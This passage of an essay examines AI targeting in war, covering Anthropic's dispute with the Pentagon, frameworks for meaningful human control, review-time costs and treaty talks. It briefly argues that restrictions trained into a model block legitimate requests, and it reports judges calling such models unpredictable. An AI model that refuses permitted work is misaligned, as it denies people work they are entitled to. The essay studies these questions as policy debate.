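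In September 2014, 43 reservists from Israel's Unit 8200 published a letter refusing to take part in operations against Palestinians. They wrote that the unit spied on people who had nothing to do with violence, and that the authorities used the information for political persecution and to recruit informers. No court protected them as the German court had protected Pfaff. The army condemned the letter and later dismissed them from reserve duty in the unit.

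They were objecting to surveillance, well before Lavender, but their case is relevant to AI targeting because intelligence staff can know things that an operator can't. In the 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, an officer of the same unit described how his team had chosen the threshold for rating people. Such an officer might know that a list contains many civilians, while the operator sees one convincing name after another. If software makes it harder for operators to recognise a wrongful order, engineers and analysts have more reason to speak up. Refusing may also be easier for them because they have hours or weeks to think, though they may never see the house or the family in it.

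### When the supplier refuses

Suppliers can refuse too. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but would not let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use". In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). Despite this appeal to conscience, the company's objection to autonomous weapons was largely technical. It said the most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them yet, though such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence.

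The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred its contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work. The government argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable its systems during operations (Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic*, 2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may decline government business but objected to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses". OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If so, the Pentagon can accept such a limit on some terms.

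On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports the majority's holding that training a model not to perform certain tasks can count as manipulating it under the relevant law, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing a restriction the government disliked. In August, a California court had set aside a parallel designation made under a narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November,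 Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas called it "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both suggested that this could justify the Pentagon in distrusting the supplier. An operator could give the same reason for distrusting a target proposed by such a model.

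But a company's refusal differs from a soldier's. Anthropic ruled out a class of uses in advance, while an operator may refuse to strike one man because of something he has learned about that man. The company risks losing business, but a soldier has sworn an oath and can go to prison. The company's decision also affects many more people. If an operator refuses, his commander can assign the strike to someone else, whereas a restriction trained into a model affects everyone who uses it, including people with good reasons for their requests.

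That is a fair argument for letting governments, rather than suppliers, decide what an army may do with its software. But it doesn't help the operator much, because even under a contract that permits all lawful uses, he still has to find out whether the man in the house is a fighter.

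## What kind of human control would satisfy both demands?

An operator can find out whether the man in the house is a fighter, and act on the answer, only if the army gives him evidence, time and the authority to stop the strike. Campaigners and diplomats call this "meaningful human control", meaning that the people in control understand the situation, can change the outcome and can fairly be held responsible for it. The principle of discrimination requires such control because somebody has to catch the software's mistakes, and conscience requires it because somebody has to judge the attack and answer for it.

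*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. By 2014 it had become a central theme of UN talks. Almost everyone likes the idea, but there is no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define the term precisely. They began with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. It requires that the process leading to the action respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a stranger collapse across the street, know he should help, and still be unable to leave the house, because his decisions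 don't respond to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people, the software and the weapon as a single decision-making process, and set two conditions for it:

- **Tracking.** The process responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
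- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracking depends on what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose a commander doesn't want to attack a place where there are children. The system tracks this reason only if it would report children when they are there and wouldn't report them when they aren't. A good record doesn't prove that the system meets this condition. One image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. No system responds correctly every time, so people also have to decide how reliable it must be.

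Under tracing, a person can be responsible because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot who will have to rely on a collision-avoidance system in an emergency should make sure beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to. He can't inspect every part himself, so the designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

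The most useful part of the tracing condition is that the same person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Programmers may know exactly where a system fails but assume that dealing with this is the commander's job. The commander may accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Nobody would then both know about the danger and feel obliged to prevent it, even if everyone involved were honest and competent.

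### The phone and the radar

In the invented case of the bus driver, the software proposed striking his house because his cousin, a fighter, had given him a phone. If the cousin had kept the phone and lived in the house, the operator would have seen the same score and approved the same strike. The process therefore failed to track the most important fact, which was whether the person using the phone was a fighter. An operator with the same software could have made the process respond to that fact by checking who was using the phone.

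The commander in that case had read the manual's warning and the analyst's report. If he also understood that he would have to answer for the strike, he met the tracing condition. The family's relatives would then know whom to blame, but the family would still have been killed.

An autonomous weapon makes both conditions harder to meet. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Peter Asaro and others think a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, disagrees. He argues that if commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures before they release the weapon, it will operate only where it does what they intend, and that they are responsible if they release it anywhere else.

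Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that nobody has to be controlling the weapon when it fires, but they doubt that today's procedures are enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would need to consider before launching such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained the people monitoring it are. Generals may not know all this even if a rule requires them to.

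Commanders can make the task easier by restricting where the weapon operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself. An officer who launches a Harpy for 20 minutes over a coast she has just checked does something similar. The Harpy can't recognise a school, but that doesn't matter if she has made sure there isn't one. If it could search for a month, her check would be out of date long before it stopped.

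This approach works much less well for weapons that attack people, who may surrender after she has checked.

### Control by the wrong people, for the wrong reasons

A weapon under meaningful human control can still be misused. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants, and she understands what she is doing, so it is under meaningful human control and she is guilty. Human control satisfies the principle of discrimination only if the reasons the system tracks include the immunity of civilians.

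Their definition also doesn't fully satisfy the demands of conscience, because the system can track the reasons of a designer, a legislator or a commander instead of the operator's. An operator could therefore approve names mechanically while the process as a whole remained under human control. That may be acceptable if everyone knows that his job is clerical and somebody else examines the targets. But if the army says that the operator makes the final decision, his reasons have to be able to change the outcome, or he takes the blame for a decision he never really made.

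The framework is also difficult to apply because people can disagree about which reasons are relevant and whose reasons they should be. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to make it easier to apply by resolving an ambiguity in it, but an army needs something more concrete.

### Nine practical conditions

The table shows what the two conditions, together with the demands of discrimination and conscience, could mean in practice.

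| Condition | Targeting support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Something other than the data behind the score, such as a recent photograph | A fresh survey of everything in the area that the weapon might attack |
| Time | Enough to open the file and follow up a doubt | Enough to finish the survey before launch |
| Power to stop | No strike without the operator's approval | A way to call off the attack, or a very short search if the link may fail |
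| Stated uncertainty | The age of each record and the number of similar cases behind the score | The conditions in which tests found the weapon unreliable |
| Limits on place and duration | Approval expires after a few hours or if the target moves | A fixed area and a fixed time |
| Legal review | Before first use and after every major change | The same |
| Training | Practice on old files that contain mistakes | Practice with the weapon's known failures |
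| Records | What the operator saw, how long he had and how many approvals his commander wanted | The settings, who chose them and what the sensors detected |
| Protection for those who say no | No penalty for rejecting a target in good faith | No penalty for declining to launch in good faith |

The evidence has to be independent because, as at Minab, two sources that rely on the same old record will agree even if that record is wrong.

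An operator's power to stop a strike depends on what happens if he does nothing. Suppose a system strikes unless he objects within 30 seconds. If he is distracted or still reading, the strike goes ahead, and the records will look much the same as if he had agreed to it. If the system instead needs his approval, his hesitation delays the attack.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to review whether a new weapon would break international law. A review of an artillery shell may stay valid for decades, but a model can behave differently after engineers retrain it, so the army would have to review it again.

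Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, adds that auditors should keep their test cases secret so that developers can't tune a system to pass them, that named people should be accountable, and that deployment should have tiered thresholds. Chateigner applied these proposals to eight cases between 1988 and 2025 and concluded that each safeguard addresses a known kind of failure but none is sufficient alone. This conclusion is plausible, although it is easier to say what would have prevented a past disaster than to show that a safeguard works. For example, an operator who has ten minutes to review a target but no evidence can't check the system's score. Even with both time and evidence, he may approve targets if he expects to lose his post for rejecting them.

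An army could test several of the conditions at once by planting false files among the real ones, with a safeguard to prevent any strike based on them. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by showing them images of fake weapons. If operators approved most of the planted files, the army would know its review was failing. It could then give some operators more time or better evidence and see which helped.

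### The cost of looking properly

The invented territory from the discussion of false positives illustrates how much work proper reviews would take. The software marked 36,700 people, 9,700 of whom were not fighters. Suppose that reviewers who spend 20 seconds on each name catch 20% of these mistakes, while those who spend ten minutes catch 80%.

| | 20 seconds per name | 10 minutes per name |
|---|---|---|
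| Total working time | about 204 hours | about 6,117 hours |
| Time for 100 analysts working ten hours a day | about 2 hours | about 6 days |
| Wrongly marked people removed | 1,940 | 7,760 |
| Wrongly marked people left | 7,760 | 1,940 |
| Precision of the remaining list | about 78% | about 93% |

The longer review takes about 5,900 more hours and removes 5,820 more non-fighters from the target list, which is about one extra hour of work for each person removed. If the army would otherwise have bombed these people in their homes, it would struggle to find a way to protect civilians that takes less work.

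The 20% and 80% are assumptions, and an army would need something like the planted files to find the real figures. The table also assumes that reviewers never reject a real fighter. If the longer review wrongly removed 5% of the 27,000 fighters from the list, some of those 1,350 might go on to kill people.

Even after the first team spent ten minutes on each name, about one in 15 people left on the list would not be a fighter. A second team with different evidence could review the remaining 28,940 names at the same pace in about 4,800 hours. If it also caught 80% of the mistakes, 388 people who are not fighters would remain on the list. It would probably catch fewer, because the mistakes the first team missed are likely to be harder to spot.

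But the army doesn't have to review the whole list before its first strike. At 100 strikes a day, ten-minute reviews would take less than 17 hours of work a day, which two analysts could do in ten-hour shifts.

### What governments accept

The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" instead of "meaningful human control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. The version in force in spring 2026 dated from January 2023.

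The directive contains several of the nine conditions. The Pentagon must test weapons in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and the Pentagon must test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. Senior officials normally must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it.

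In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations, and said that human judgement doesn't have to mean manual control. This flexibility is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs different supervision from a drone over a city, but it gives outsiders little basis for saying that a particular level is too low. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, though Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

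A larger gap is that the directive covers weapon systems, so it appears not to cover software that only recommends targets. Even a perfect version might therefore have had no effect on how planners used Maven before the strike on Minab.

Britain's Ministry of Defence took a similar approach in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Ministers could reconsider how much involvement a particular weapon needs without rewriting the policy.

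The ICRC wants a binding treaty with firmer limits, and in August 2026 it published a working paper on what the treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026). Anews reports that after the November conference in Geneva, the ICRC repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and urged states to prohibit unpredictable ones too. Since 2021 it has also proposed restricting the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and requiring human supervision. It is easier to establish whether a weapon searched for people or flew for more than an hour than whether its commander exercised an appropriate level of judgement. But these proposals also cover only autonomous weapons, so they wouldn't restrict a list like Lavender's.

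In September 2026, government experts meeting in Geneva agreed on a text affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). These cuts weaken the idea of control, because a commander can hardly understand the likely effects of a weapon whose behaviour she can't predict.

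Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met again in Geneva in November. Nearly 100 countries had called for negotiations on a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a Swissinfo report relayed by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. But the convention's members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so members agreed to a two-year mandate only to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Experts may recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward, while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

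Opponents of a treaty have some serious reasons. Washington and Moscow prefer national guidelines, and Washington sought flexibility over how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. A treaty that fixed one level of control could prohibit a safe defensive weapon or fail to anticipate a dangerous new one. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a software update can turn a drone that needs a person's approval into one that doesn't. Inspectors might find nothing wrong with the drone, and a government that respected the treaty could face another that cheated.

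National guidelines are even more vulnerable to cheating, since a government can change its own rules or waive them when it is in a hurry. A treaty would at least give other states and investigators a common standard to apply after a strike.

### Can an army afford to be slower?

A commander could accept all nine conditions in principle and still worry about losing to an enemy who ignores them. But Monocle's *Balancing ethics and efficiency* warns that a faster pace can leave less time for verification, so that mistakes lead to strikes more quickly. The strength of the commander's worry depends on the target.

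Spending ten minutes checking a building that has stood in the same place for years does not risk losing the target. US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day, and checking each for ten minutes would take about 167 hours of work. Ten people, the size of Central Command's civilian-harm team before the cuts, could do that in under two days, or spend an hour on each target and finish in ten days. The United States chose when to begin, so an enemy's faster software is a poor excuse for skipping these checks.

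A ship's crew has only seconds to respond to an approaching missile, so they have to do most of their thinking beforehand, when they decide where to switch on the ship's automatic guns, what the guns may shoot at and when to switch them off. This is compatible with meaningful human control if the crew know what else is in the sky, as the crews of the Patriot batteries and the Vincennes needed to.

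The objection is strongest for targets that appear briefly. Suppose a truck fires rockets at a town and drives away within five minutes, but the army needs ten minutes to verify the target. The truck escapes and may fire again. An enemy who skips the checks will destroy more such trucks, and people on the slower side may die as a result.

The army can reduce this disadvantage by mapping the civilian buildings in advance and deciding what evidence will be enough. A rocket launcher is also a military objective by nature, so the operator mainly has to confirm that the vehicle is a launcher and see who is nearby. He doesn't have to investigate who lives in a building or who owns a phone. Some launchers will still escape, but armies already have to accept this when the law forbids an attack because it would kill too many civilians. Under Article 51, an enemy's violations don't release an army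 from its duties towards civilians.

Requiring people to understand a recommendation could also lead an army to reject its software's best recommendations. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that at first baffled human experts. A targeting program might likewise detect a pattern that no analyst can explain. But an analyst can check a surprising target without understanding how the program found it. If independent evidence confirms that the target is a headquarters, the army can use the discovery. If the only evidence is the program's own score, the analyst can't tell a brilliant recommendation from a mistaken one.

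### Can a checklist have a conscience?

Some critics of military AI think procedures like these are part of the problem. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, argues that work on "responsible AI" concentrates on turning responsibility into design requirements and legal compliance. She considers this work important but thinks it risks "hollowing out" what it means to think ethically about new technology in war. The word "responsibility" comes from the Latin for pledging something in return. In her view, responsibility is a relationship in which someone answers to other people and sees them as human beings instead of data points.

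She made the argument at greater length a year earlier. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. International humanitarian law and just war theory were never meant as checklists. Early just war thinkers wanted people to consider carefully what they were doing.
2. To take moral responsibility for killing, people need room to reflect on their relation to those they may kill. They also have to tolerate questions that have no clean answer.
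3. Armies use AI to kill faster and on a larger scale, which leaves no room for such reflection. AI also turns anyone it identifies as a target into an object.
4. Writing ethics into software or procedures can't solve these problems. It makes killing look like a technical task and turns moral limits into settings that powerful people can adjust.

Filler, who works at a US defence institute, reaches a similar conclusion. He distinguishes "procedural correctness" from "responsibility of conscience" and thinks commanders in war never have a completely clean option.

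An army could turn the nine conditions into a checklist that an operator could complete in 20 seconds. The checklist might even make things worse, because his commander could use it as evidence that everyone had acted responsibly.

But procedures can also create the room for reflection that Schwarz wants, for example by giving the operator ten minutes to decide and protecting him if he refuses. Without such rules, even a very conscientious operator may have 20 seconds and good reason to fear his superiors. The form could also have a space for him to write down what persuades him that this man is a fighter and what else might explain the evidence, instead of a box to tick for "target verified". Operators would soon learn to copy old answers, so a superior would have to read some of them and ask about the details.

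Schwarz's claim that AI immediately turns a person into an object also seems too strong. A sniper who recognises an enemy uniform is classifying a person too, and may still decide to spare him. What the operator sees probably matters more than whether software found the target. A screen that shows who else lives in a targeted house, and the bicycles outside, makes it harder for the operator to forget that people are inside.

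She is right, though, that compliance leaves out a larger question. The nine conditions apply to one target or one launch at a time, so an army could meet them at every house while fighting a war it should have ended months ago. She suggests asking whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. An operator can't answer that from a target file, so the question falls to the generals and politicians who decide how many strikes to make.

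A fixed review time would at least give them a reason to face the question. If analysts must examine each target for ten minutes before the army may strike it, 20 analysts working ten hours a day can clear at most 1,200 targets a day. At an hour per target, they can clear 200. A general who wants more would have to ask for more analysts or order the existing ones to spend less time on each target, and his choice would be on record.
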